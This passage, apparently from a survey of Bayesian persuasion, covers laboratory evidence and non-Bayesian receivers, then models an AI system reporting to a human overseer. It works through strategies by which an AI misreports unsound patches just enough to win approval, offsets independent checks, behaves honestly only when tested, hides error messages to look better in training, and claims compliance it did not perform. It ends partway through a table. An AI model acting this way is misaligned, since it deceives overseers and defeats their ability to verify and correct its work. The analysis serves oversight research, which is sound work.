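Fréchette and colleagues also ran a simpler version of their experiment, with two messages instead of three. The correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.41, still below the predicted 0.5, and the share of strategies that looked like noise fell from 21 to 13 percent. These results suggest that complexity explains some of the mistakes but not most.

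There is less evidence on competing senders. Rentschler and Samad (2026), in *Reducing misinformation on social media*, tested competition among media firms alongside fact-checking. A summary from the research centre CGO, also titled *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media*, reports that competition may improve the accuracy of news from unbiased firms. That result doesn't directly apply to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, who are both biased.

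### How far the results carry

The students came from three American universities, and those in the two New York experiments earned about $30 to $37 on average. Experienced lobbyists and lawyers have more at stake, more practice and advisers to help them, so they may be less likely to waste their commitment power. Deception aversion may also be weaker in people whose job is to persuade. But it may be stronger when deception does more harm, as misleading a patient can do far more harm than misleading someone about the colour of an urn.

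Laboratory experiments also build in much of what the theory assumes. The software enforces commitment, shows the receiver the exact signal and gives both players the prior. Participants have no existing opinions about the urn, and they can't build reputations because partners change every round. These experiments therefore test whether people use commitment and respond to it, but not whether a sender outside the laboratory would keep his word or a receiver would find out what he had promised.

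In many of Farina and colleagues' treatments, senders became more selective and receivers more sceptical with practice. Everyone learned the truth after each round, and the researchers analysed only the later rounds. Senders may be less skilful and receivers more trusting when they meet only once, or when receivers never learn whether they were misled.

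## Receivers with other priors, private information or biased updating

In laboratory experiments, receivers needed different amounts of evidence to be persuaded, and many misread the evidence they got. The basic model includes neither possibility. Relaxing its assumptions changes how much the sender reveals, and sometimes leaves the receiver better off than a perfectly rational one would be.

### A judge with private information

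Suppose the prosecutor thinks the judge's threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. The evidence that wins the most convictions from a lenient judge never persuades a strict one, so it averages 30 convictions per 100 defendants. Evidence that raises the posterior to 0.8 persuades both and yields 37.5. He therefore designs his evidence for the strict judge and reports only 11 percent of innocent defendants as guilty, compared with 43 percent when he knows the judge is lenient. His uncertainty benefits the lenient judge, who now reaches the correct verdict 92.5 percent of the time instead of 70.

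Uncertainty about the judge's type doesn't always make the sender reveal more. If more than 62.5 percent of judges are lenient, he does better when he aims to persuade only the lenient ones. Strict judges then see weaker evidence than he would have shown them had he recognised them.

With only two verdicts, the prosecutor gains nothing by offering a menu of investigations to sort the judges. Let r be the judge's threshold, and let convicting be worth 1 − r to her if the defendant is guilty and −r if he is innocent. Under any single investigation, her expected payoff is a convex function of r, and its slope is minus her probability of convicting. A judge who picks her favourite item from a menu gets the maximum of these functions, which is also convex and lies between her payoffs from no disclosure and full disclosure. Gentzkow and Kamenica's result on feasible posterior means then implies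 that some single investigation gives every judge the same payoff as the menu and, apart from ties, the same probability of convicting. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2017 for receivers who choose between two actions and whose private information is unrelated to the state.

A judge may also have private information about the case. Suppose she has heard a witness who is right 60 percent of the time, and the prosecutor doesn't know what the witness said. The witness alone can't change her verdict, since even an accusation raises the probability of guilt only to 39 percent. The prosecutor does best to provide evidence strong enough to persuade her even if the witness has spoken for the defendant. Such evidence would raise an uninformed judge's probability of guilt to 60 percent. This lowers the conviction rate from 60 to 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent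 of the time. She reaches the same verdict whatever the witness said, but she gains from having heard him because the prosecutor had to provide stronger evidence.

### Open disagreement

The sender and receiver may also start from different priors, with each knowing the other's prior but not revising their own in response. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that the sender can still use the concave closure, because each of the receiver's posteriors corresponds to exactly one of the sender's, whatever the signal.

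If the prosecutor's prior is 0.3 and the judge's is 0.2, her odds of guilt are always 7/12 of his. She convicts when her probability of guilt reaches 0.5, which is when his reaches about 0.63, so he expects 47.5 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. If her prior is 0.4, he expects 76.7. In this example, disagreement only makes it harder or easier for him to persuade her.

It can do more when there are at least three states and the receiver's action is a matter of degree. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from the project, and the actual benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2.

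| | Benefit 1 | Benefit 1.5 | Benefit 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's prior | 85% | 10% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.7 |

The politician expects the right test to raise the bureaucrat's effort, even though he is already more optimistic than she is. Without a test, his effort is 1.7. She expects a test that reveals the benefit exactly to lower his average effort to 1.1. Her best test reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks the second result has a 90 percent chance, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. He gives it a 60 percent chance, so he still expects his effort to average 1.7.

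The politician gains because the result that raises the bureaucrat's effort is one she considers more likely than he does. With two states, no test could do this, because only evidence for the better state would raise his effort, and the bureaucrat, who is more optimistic, would always consider that evidence more likely than she does. With three or more states, Alonso and Câmara prove that a test that benefits the sender exists for almost every pair of priors, provided the receiver's action equals his expected value of the state and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action and always responds to it. This holds even for a sender who wants to make the receiver's payoff as low as possible.

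This gain is an expectation under the politician's prior. If the bureaucrat's prior is accurate instead, the test leaves average effort at 1.7, and the politician gains nothing.

### Treating related facts as unrelated

A receiver can have the wrong prior because she overlooks a connection. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a company that asks a consultant whether to continue a project. The company wants to continue only if the project is profitable, and the consultant wants it to continue only if the project is sustainable. Each gets a payoff of 1 when the decision suits them and 0 otherwise. Of all projects, 35 percent are sustainable, 30 percent are profitable, and 15 percent are both.

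A company that knows this gains nothing from the advice. The consultant recommends continuing every sustainable project and a third of the profitable but unsustainable ones, which leaves the company just willing to follow her. She gets the decision she wants 95 percent of the time, while the company is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if it ended every project.

A naive company treats sustainability and profitability as independent, so it thinks only 10.5 percent of projects are both. To convince it, the consultant must recommend 72 percent of the profitable but unsustainable projects. Her success rate falls to 89 percent, and the company's rises to 76 percent.

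Senkov and Kerman prove that the receiver gains from this mistake if and only if it makes the states in which both sides want the same action seem less likely than they are. The mistake can also hurt the company. Suppose only 5 percent of projects are both sustainable and profitable, with the totals still at 35 and 30 percent. The naive company still thinks the figure is 10.5 percent, so it overestimates how often the consultant's interests match its own. When the consultant gives the advice that is best for her, the company is right only 62 percent of the time, so it would do better without a consultant.

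### Judges who misuse evidence

A judge with the right prior may still react too little or too much to evidence. Suppose she moves only 80 percent of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior. To bring her belief to 0.5, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring a Bayesian judge to 0.55, so he gets 54.5 convictions. If she moved less than about 29 percent of the way, even conclusive proof of guilt wouldn't persuade her.

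Now suppose the judge underweights the prior, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of guilt by the strength of the evidence. She uses the square root of the prior odds instead, which raises them from 0.43 to 0.65.

| Judge | Innocent defendants reported as guilty | Convictions per 100 | Just verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 43% | 60 | 70 |
| Moves 80 percent of the way | 35% | 54.5 | 75.5 |
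| Neglects the base rate | 65% | 75.8 | 54.2 |

The stubborn judge does better than the rational one because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. The judge who neglects the base rate does worse than she would by acquitting everyone.

De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, identify a large class of updating mistakes for which the concave closure still works. The receiver's belief after a message must depend only on her prior and on the posterior that a Bayesian would hold. The sender can then replace his usual payoff at each Bayesian posterior with the payoff he gets when she acts on her distorted version of it, and take the concave closure of the result. They prove that a rule belongs to this class if and only if her belief depends on the message only through how likely it is in each state relative to the others, and not on its label, its overall frequency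 or the messages she might have seen instead. Both biased judges in the table meet this condition. So does a Bayesian receiver with a different prior, which is why the method also works in Alonso and Câmara's model.

When the receiver's updating is biased, recommending actions may not be enough. A sender facing a rational receiver can merge messages that lead to the same action. But if there are three or more states, a receiver who overreacts to evidence may act differently after the merged message, because her distorted belief after it need not be a mixture of her beliefs after the separate messages. The sender may therefore need more messages than actions, but never more messages than states.

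De Clippel and Zhang show that if two updating rules in this class each give different beliefs for different Bayesian posteriors, neither rule is better for the sender in every problem. Bayes' rule meets this condition, so replacing it with another rule that does so does not make the receiver easier to persuade in every problem, or harder in every problem.

*Correlation neglect*, which means treating copies of the same evidence as independent, falls outside the class. Suppose a test returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 90 percent of innocent ones, and the prosecutor submits the result as nine separate reports. A judge who counts all nine multiplies the odds of guilt by 10/9 nine times, reaches a belief of 0.525, and convicts the 93 defendants in 100 who test "guilty". According to de Clippel and Zhang, Levy and colleagues have shown that a sender facing such a receiver can get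 close to his ideal outcome.

### Evidence in instalments

A Bayesian judge reaches the same belief whether she hears the evidence all at once or in stages, so a prosecutor can't gain from its timing. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that he often can if she updates only part of the way.

When the prosecutor's investigation clears a defendant, the judge who moves only 80 percent of the way to the Bayesian posterior lowers her belief in his guilt to 0.06 instead of 0. Since she hasn't ruled out guilt, the prosecutor can order another test. If that test reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and about 4 percent of innocent ones, a "guilty" result is just strong enough for her to convict. Retesting everyone he has cleared raises convictions from 54.5 to 56.4 per 100 defendants, and all the additional people convicted are innocent.

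Azrieli and Das study problems with two actions where the sender always prefers the same one. They assume that the receiver never rules out a state completely but does learn from repeated evidence, and they prove that the sender gains in this way in every such problem if and only if no signal moves her belief in the same direction whatever its message. They don't compute the best sequence, which is hard to find even in simple cases, but they give a limit on what the sender can achieve. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's expected belief in his guilt can't rise above her prior. If that prior is 0.3, her belief can reach 0.5 for at most 60 percent of innocent defendants, which caps convictions at 72 per 100. This is more than the 60 the prosecutor gets from a Bayesian judge, so a judge who looks harder to persuade may be easier to persuade, given enough time.

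Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that under mild conditions, timing makes no difference to the sender, whatever the persuasion problem, if and only if the receiver's updating rule is *divisible*. This means that she reaches the same belief whether she processes two messages together or one after the other. A judge who uses the prior correctly but exaggerates the strength of every piece of evidence can have a divisible rule. A judge who neglects the base rate does not, because she discounts her starting belief again each time she updates. An empty report from the prosecutor raises her belief in guilt from 0.3 to about 0.4, and a single investigation then gets him 86.6 convictions instead of 75.8. With enough empty reports, he could convict almost everyone.

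Kobayashi concedes that such outcomes seem unnatural. Experiments on how a person responds to one piece of evidence don't show that she would apply the same rule to a long series of empty reports, and she would probably start to wonder why they kept coming. The case for gradual persuasion is stronger when each report contains real evidence.

### When the sender doubts his own assumptions

All these calculations assume that the sender knows which mistake the receiver makes. A sender who is unsure can average his payoffs over several updating rules in de Clippel and Zhang's class and use the concave closure as before, but he needs probabilities for those rules, which he may not have.

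The prosecutor usually loses little from small doubts about the judge. If the judge's threshold might be as high as 0.52, the prosecutor can aim for 0.52 and still get 57.7 convictions. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, find that typical persuasion problems are robust to a very small amount of ignorance about the receiver's preferences, although some are not. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior and judges each signal by the prior that is worst for him. This sender still needs only two messages.

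Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider a sender who fears that the receiver may have other sources of information. For each signal, he first computes the payoff it guarantees if an adversary sees his message, adds whatever evidence hurts him most and breaks the receiver's ties against him. He keeps only the signals with the highest guarantee and, among those, picks the one that does best if his original assumptions are right.

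The sender's highest guaranteed payoff always equals the payoff from full disclosure, which is 30 convictions in the courtroom example, since a hostile source could reveal everything and the sender could do so first. The prosecutor's usual signal guarantees him nothing, because a hostile witness could prove the guilt of a few of the 60, as the defence lawyer did, and the rest would be acquitted. The same tactic works against any evidence that isn't conclusive, so full disclosure is the only robust choice.

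A cautious sender need not reveal everything in other cases. Dworczak and Pavan describe a defendant who is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 2/3. She gives the maximum sentence if, supposing he is guilty, a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. Otherwise the sentence rises in a straight line from the minimum with the chance of a felony. The prosecutor wants the longest expected sentence. With a minimum of one year and a maximum of ten, his options are:

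| Signal | Expected sentence if the judge has no other source | Guaranteed expected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Best under the standard model: mixes half of the innocent with the guilty | 7.5 years | 0 |
| Robust: reveals innocence, but not which crime | 5 years | 2.75 years |
| Full disclosure | 2.75 years | 2.75 years |

The robust signal hides which crime the defendant committed because the worst a hostile witness can do is reveal it, which would give the prosecutor the same payoff as full disclosure. Mixing innocent defendants with guilty ones is riskier, because a witness could use the judge's doubt to get the guilty defendants acquitted too.

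Dworczak and Pavan's general rule is that the sender must separate two states if some mixture of them would give him less than revealing which one had occurred. He then solves the usual persuasion problem subject to that rule. The most informative robust signals are therefore never strictly less informative than the standard best signal. The rule also applies when a seller can charge different groups of customers different prices. If the sender wants to help the customers, the division that is best for them is already robust, because they gain nothing when the seller knows their valuations, so no mixture can give them less. If he wants to raise the seller's profit, he must reveal every valuation.

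A sender who puts the worst case first, however unlikely it is, is being extremely cautious. Dworczak and Pavan show that, under fairly general conditions, a sender who maximises a weighted average of his payoff in the worst case and his payoff in the case he expects makes the same choice, as long as he puts enough weight on the worst case. In the original courtroom example, the prosecutor discloses everything if that weight is above one half. If it is below one half, he keeps the signal that gets 60 convictions when no witness appears.

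## An AI system as sender and a human overseer as receiver

People who supervise AI systems often depend on those systems for information about their work. A coding assistant may write a patch (a change to a program), test it and summarise the results for the person who decides whether to use it. In the model, the AI system is the sender and the overseer is the receiver. The state is what the system knows about its work. The signal is its *reporting policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each report given what the system knows. The message is the report on one patch, and the overseer's action is to approve or reject it.

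The state includes only what the system knows or could find out. If both the system and its tests missed a bug, no reporting policy can reveal it. The sender's payoff represents whatever the system's training rewarded. A system rewarded for approvals may learn a reporting policy that is good at getting them, whether or not it has anything like a desire for approval.

### Approving patches

Suppose 80 percent of an AI system's patches are sound and the system can tell which ones. The overseer gains 1 by approving a sound patch, loses 19 by approving an unsound one and gets 0 by rejecting. She therefore approves a patch only if she thinks it is at least 95 percent likely to be sound, so without a report she rejects every patch.

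A system that gets a payoff of 1 for each approval does best to report every sound patch as sound, along with 4 in 19 (about 21 percent) of the unsound ones. Of every 100 patches, it then reports 84.2 as sound, and 4.2 of those are unsound, so a report of "sound" is right exactly 95 percent of the time. The overseer approves all 84.2. Her gains from the sound patches and her losses from the unsound ones cancel out, so she does no better than if she had rejected everything. Full disclosure would be worth 0.8 per patch to her.

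The overseer might add an independent check, such as a second set of tests that the AI system doesn't control. Suppose the check never flags a sound patch and catches a fixed share of the unsound ones. The system can then report more unsound patches as sound, because the check will remove some of them before she decides.

| Unsound patches the check catches | Unsound patches the AI reports as sound | Patches approved | Overseer's gain per patch |
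|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 84.2% | 0 |
| 50% | 42% | 84.2% | 0 |
| 79% | 100% | 84.2% | 0 |
| 90% | 100% | 82% | 0.42 |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.80 |

If the check catches fewer than about 79 percent of unsound patches, the system can offset it completely, as the sender in Min and Ederer's model does with lie detection. The students in Samad and Rentschler's fact-checking experiment didn't make this adjustment, but training a system against the check could produce it without anyone planning that.

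The overseer does better if the system can't tell which patches she will check. Suppose she checks a random half of the patches with tests that catch 75 percent of unsound ones. If the system misreported as many unsound patches as the tests allow, she would reject every unchecked patch, so it does better to report only 21 percent of unsound patches as sound. She then gains nothing on the unchecked half and 0.6 per patch on the checked half, an average of 0.3. She would gain nothing by openly checking every patch with the same tests. Secrecy helps her until she checks more than about 96 percent of patches, when the system does better to misreport more and let her reject the unchecked ones.

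*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (2021) belongs to a separate literature on Bayesian persuasion with outside checks. It studies a series of experiments in which the sender designs some and takes the others as given, with two possible states. In an extended version, the receiver moves first and chooses some or all of the experiments that the sender must take as given. An overseer who sets up her tests before deploying a system is in the receiver's position.

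### An overseer who commits first

Like the judge, the overseer would get full disclosure if she could commit to approving only on proof. She would then approve 80 of every 100 patches and gain 0.8 per patch, while the system would lose only 4.2 approvals per 100 patches. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that the order of events doesn't prevent the receiver from committing before the sender does.

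This commitment is hard to keep. If the system's "sound" reports were right 96 percent of the time, an overseer who held out for proof would give up about 0.17 per patch by not approving them. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) studies a receiver who makes refusal credible by attaching a penalty to the action the sender wants. In its example, a regulator publicly promises to end a tax break before she meets the industry's lobbyists, so that breaking the promise would damage her.

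If each approval costs the overseer a fixed 0.5, she approves a patch only when she is at least 97.5 percent confident that it is sound. The system then halves the share of unsound patches that it reports as sound, but the cost of approving cancels her gain from the better reports. The published version, *Resisting persuasion* (2021), proves that fixed costs never raise the receiver's payoff, that random ones can, and that the best random cost leads the sender to reveal everything.

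In the patch example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that approving a patch will cost the overseer 1, and she finds out whether the cost applies only after the system has settled its reporting policy. When it does, she approves only patches she is certain are sound. If the system keeps reporting 21 percent of unsound patches as sound, it reports 84.2 of every 100 patches as sound, and she approves 95 percent of those on average, or 80. Revealing everything also gets it 80 approvals, so a slightly higher chance of the cost makes full disclosure its best choice. Her gain is then about 0.76 per patch. The cost distribution that is best for her keeps a 95 percent chance of no cost and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 1, which raises her gain to 0.78.

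An organisation could get the same effect without burning money by sending slightly more than one patch in 20, chosen at random, to a reviewer who may approve only on proof. The system would then prove every sound patch, so the strict reviewer would reject no sound patches and the average gain would be the full 0.8. This assumes that the system's training takes the rule into account, since a policy that never adjusts will keep producing reports that the strict reviewer rejects. It also assumes that proof is attainable. If the system's best evidence still leaves a 2 percent chance that a patch is unsound, a reviewer who requires 99 percent certainty will approve nothing.

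### How much one biased system can tell her

Yachbes and Tardos ask how much an overseer can learn from a single biased AI system if she can neither commit nor consult a rival system, as she can in the model of Collina and colleagues. In their model, the state is a string of n bits, which can represent a piece of work with n parts, where 1 means that a part is sound. The overseer judges each part and scores a point for every correct judgement, while the system scores a point for every part she judges sound. She judges a part sound if the probability that it is sound is above one half, and may judge it either way at exactly one half.

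Let R₀ be the overseer's expected score without a report. By the main theorem, her expected score under any signal that is best for the system is at most (n + R₀)/2, halfway between R₀ and a perfect score of n. Since she can always get half the parts right without help, R₀ is at least n/2, so her score with the signal is at most 3R₀/2.

The proof first adds the overseer's score to the system's. When the overseer judges a sound part correctly, each side gets a point. An unsound part gives one point in total, to the overseer if she spots it and to the system if she doesn't. With n parts, the combined expected score is therefore at most n + P, where P is the expected number of sound parts, so the overseer's expected score is at most n + P minus whatever the system secures.

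Yachbes and Tardos then find a signal that always does well for the system. It draws a second, fictitious version of the work from the prior and shows her both versions without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so she judges a part sound if it is sound in at least one version. If a part is sound with probability p, she judges it sound with probability 2p − p². Let M be the most the system could earn if it could persuade her about each part separately, which is the sum over parts of the smaller of 2p and 1. This signal earns the system at least (M + P)/2, so its best signal does too. Her score is therefore at most n + P − (M + P)/2. Since R₀ equals n + P − M, this is the bound.

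If the parts are independent, the overseer gains nothing, because the system can use the prosecutor's strategy on each part separately and reach M exactly, which leaves her with R₀. Weak dependence helps her only a little. If every state has at least 90 percent of the probability it would have under independence, her score on a ten-part piece of work can rise by at most one point.

Stronger correlations can help the overseer more, because one report has to suit every part at once. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-part example in which five parts are sound with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 2/5. Without a report, she expects to get 3.1 parts right. Under one of the system's best signals, she expects to get 3.9 right, which is 39/31, or about 1.26, times as many. The best possible general bound on this ratio therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and they leave its exact value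 open.

This gain is not guaranteed. In the example, a system that stays silent gets five parts judged sound, as long as she resolves ties in its favour. No signal can get it more than five, so it has no reason to choose the informative signal over silence. The theorem assumes the system chooses whichever optimal signal is best for her, so it shows only how much she might learn. It also counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it doesn't cover the overseer of the patches, for whom one kind is 19 times as bad as the other.

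### Whether a trained policy is a commitment

All of these results assume that the AI system has committed to its reporting policy and that the overseer knows that policy. An AI system seems to meet the first condition better than any human sender. Once its developer stops training and releases it, its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed. Every report then follows the same rule, so the system, unlike the prosecutor, doesn't need a law or a reputation to hold it to its policy.

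Repeated use can also make the policy known. The overseer can plant patches that she knows to be unsound and count how many the system reports as sound. This shows her how it reports in each state, whereas Lin and Liu's receiver sees only overall frequencies. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that a person who knows an assistant's fixed policy, and how the environment works, can form calibrated beliefs about the world even if the assistant interferes with what she sees. She doesn't need to know the exact policy if she has a calibrated prior over the possible policies.

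In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that developers commit in advance, through training, to a strategy of maximising engagement in which cues such as fluency and confidence can override accuracy. Hila calls these commitments nested "quasi-commitments", since users add further rules through their prompts, but offers no formal model or data for the claim. The term also obscures the fact that users don't know what the developers have committed to, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver sees the signal before she sees any message.

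Measuring the policy only partly closes this gap. If the overseer plants 100 unsound patches and the system reports 21 of them as sound, its true rate of misreporting unsound patches could easily be 29 percent. At that rate, she would lose about 0.3 per patch the system submits instead of breaking even as she expected.

A more serious objection is that a fixed policy can depend on the circumstances. If the system can tell when it is being tested, the same weights can produce honest reports in tests and dishonest ones elsewhere. The overseer would then have measured a different signal from the one in use. If the system kept to 21 percent in tests but reported every patch as sound afterwards, and she trusted the tests, she would lose 3 per patch.

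An overseer who allows for this possibility is like the judge whose prosecutor only sometimes keeps his word, so she has to demand better test results. Suppose she thinks that for one patch in ten, the system will ignore the policy she tested and call the patch sound whether or not it is. She could then rely on its reports only if it called no more than about 12 percent of unsound patches sound in her tests. The limit would be 21 percent if she expected it always to follow the tested policy. If she thinks it will ignore the policy for more than 21 percent of patches, even perfect test results shouldn't persuade her.

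The assistant's policy also changes between releases. Emmons and colleagues show that a person can stay calibrated through such changes if she knows the initial policy, the environment and the assistant's update rule. No overseer of a large model can work out its next version this way. Commitment requires that the sender's policy be fixed and that the receiver know it. The first condition holds well for a released system, but the second holds only as far as the overseer's tests resemble ordinary use.

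Whether the overseer knows the AI system's disclosure policy can matter even when the system has no bias. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that shares a person's goals and chooses which few facts about a case to show her. Suppose it can show one of two test results and always shows a failure if there is one. Someone who knows this rule and sees a pass can infer that both tests passed, while someone who doesn't know the rule learns nothing about the other test. Guo and Spiess call the first person sophisticated and the second naive, and prove that the best rule for a sophisticated person can be arbitrarily bad for a naive one.

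Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive people, which is also easier to compute. In a simulation with about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, a simple algorithm that picked up to ten facts suited to each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. It also did better than showing all 43 facts. Guo and Spiess mention in a footnote that an algorithm with other goals could still deceive by leaving out the most relevant facts, although it couldn't misstate the ones it showed.

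### Feedback from an overseer who sees only part of the work

The overseer's ignorance matters most during training, when her judgements shape the reporting policy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program infers from their choices what they value, and the system is trained to produce more of what they value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of what the system did. It assumes that each person has a fixed belief about what probably happened, given what she saw. Training then maximises how good the behaviour looks to her on average, instead of how good it is.

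In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install a piece of software and can redirect error messages so that they never appear in the log. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator isn't sure whether the assistant left the software alone or hid a failed installation. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, the assistant learns in training to hide errors. They call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, where a system wastes effort to avoid being underrated. In their second example, the user would suspect that the assistant had skipped the job if the log showed nothing, so it prints a long log that she doesn't want.

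They prove that when what happened fully determines the evaluator's observations, at least one of these faults must appear whenever training prefers a policy that isn't truly the best. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average amount by which she overrates it, minus the average amount by which she underrates it. So if a policy looks better than the best one but is worse, she must overrate it more or underrate it less than she does the best one.

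Lang and colleagues' model differs from Bayesian persuasion in one assumption, that the evaluator doesn't know the policy. She therefore interprets a silent log the same way however often the assistant hides errors. They note that the discrepancy would vanish if she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, a case they call unrealistic. Her estimates would then average to the truth, for the same reason that posteriors average to the prior. In the patch example, an overseer who believes "sound" reports are 95 percent reliable whatever the system does will approve every patch from a system trained to exploit her and lose 3 per patch.

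An overseer who knows the system's reporting policy still has to decide what to reward. The system can gain from persuasion because approval is all or nothing, with the jump at 95 percent. If she instead rewarded the system with μ, her probability that the patch is sound, its average reward would be 0.8 under any reporting policy, so it would gain nothing by shading its reports. A reward of μ² would average 0.8 for full disclosure and 0.64 for silence, so the system would prefer to tell her everything. But if she took the reports at face value, a system that called every patch sound would get the maximum reward under any of these schemes.

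Lang and colleagues also tested whether a training program does better if it accounts for what the evaluator believes when she sees each log. In simulations, this method found the truly best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth case because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her choices can't show whether she minds the suppression.

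### Promises in the text and actions in the log

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, claims that language models already do something like this. Shin gave six models tasks that specified a procedure, such as reading 50 files one at a time, and compared what the models wrote with the log of the software tools they used. In 60 sessions with the plainest prompt, no model followed the procedure, although they agreed to it at least 90 percent of the time. In other tasks, the models hid personal data before an analysis, as instructed, in only 4 percent of sessions, but recorded a reason for each decision in 97 percent. Shin argues that training rewards the text regardless of the behaviour, and that Bayesian persuasion describes the result, in which the text is the signal that best raises the user's belief that the model complied.

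The contrast between tasks is the best evidence for Shin's account, because a recorded reason is visible in the text and a skipped step usually isn't. But it is stronger evidence that the models neglect whatever isn't rewarded than that they persuade. A model that says "yes" in nearly every session and never complies is closer to uninformative cheap talk than to the prosecutor's signal, which is sometimes unfavourable. Shin also considers the cheap-talk interpretation.

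The human raters don't seem to have been persuaded either. Nine people tried to classify the sessions from the text alone, and the majority failed to recognise any of the 15 in which the model had complied. If the text had been good at convincing readers that the model had complied, they should have recognised at least these.

Shin's two theorems prove less than the paper claims. The first shows that training on text alone can't distinguish between policies that write the same text but behave differently. The honest policy is among them, so training neither favours it nor rules it out. The second shows that no one can recover information from the text that is unrelated to it, which is true of any report and doesn't establish how much the text does reveal.

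An explicit ban on reading files in batches also narrowed the gap, raising compliance to at least 90 percent in four of the six models, though GPT-4o stayed at 0 and Llama 3.3 reached only 10. A single correction during the session fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where it was tried. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Shin's practical advice is sound whichever theory is right. Logs written by the surrounding software provide evidence the model can't slant in its favour, and an automatic scorer that used the logs agreed with human reference judgements at least 95 percent of the time.

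### Systems that share the overseer's goals

In the persuasion model, the AI system withholds information because its goals differ from the overseer's. Emmons and colleagues show that a system with exactly the same goals as the overseer may sometimes withhold information too. They define a system as interfering with observations if it takes an action that gives her a garbled version of what she would have seen after another action with the same effects.

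Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for an assistant to interfere with what its human overseer sees. It may know something she doesn't and have no other way to tell her, as when it leaves a harmless line out of a log as a prearranged sign. It may limit what she sees so that her next choice reveals her preferences, though this reason disappears if she can tell it what she wants. It may also simplify what she sees because she makes more mistakes with full information. The first reason is puzzling, because more information can't hurt two players who share a payoff and play optimally. Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by judging interference by whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference in that sense.

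Shared goals don't guarantee that the assistant will leave the decision to her, either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends an earlier model in which an assistant that is unsure what a person wants always has good reason to let her switch it off. In that earlier model, she knows everything the assistant knows. In one example from the paper, she wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. She and the assistant each get the payoff in the table if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't.

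| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since it can't do much harm, and asks only about modern code. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a player who knows everything the other knows can make the decision alone. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the assistant defer to her less often.

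The overseer usually can't tell whether an assistant acts without asking because legacy code is safe or because she would refuse. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a repeated interaction in which the AI knows something about the environment, the human knows what she values, and each learns from what the other does. In each round the AI either acts or asks. The AI sees whether she is willing to oversee it only when it asks, so an AI that always acts learns nothing about her values from her decisions on oversight.

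## Experiments with language models as persuaders

An AI system acts as a sender, in the sense of the theory, if it chooses what to reveal based on how it expects the receiver to respond. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do this, but their experiments often mix selective disclosure with other ways of persuading. A sender in Bayesian persuasion chooses which true information the receiver gets and can't make anything up. A language model in conversation can select facts, but it can also argue skilfully, flood the listener with detail or invent a statistic, and researchers can't tell from a rise in agreement which of these caused it.

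Bayes plausibility gives a rough test of whether listeners allow for a persuader's motives. A rational listener's changes of belief cancel out over many cases, so if listeners' average opinion moves a long way towards whatever claim the persuader defends, they are probably not allowing for its motives.

### Debates turned into games

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) take claims from four collections of human arguments, including debates from debate.org and the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One language model, the sender, argues for a claim. Another, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, plays the receiver and rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The sender's gain is the change in that rating, averaged over 475 claims. In one version the sender writes a single message, and in the other it has three rounds and the receiver can ask questions.

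| Sender | Gain, one message | Gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
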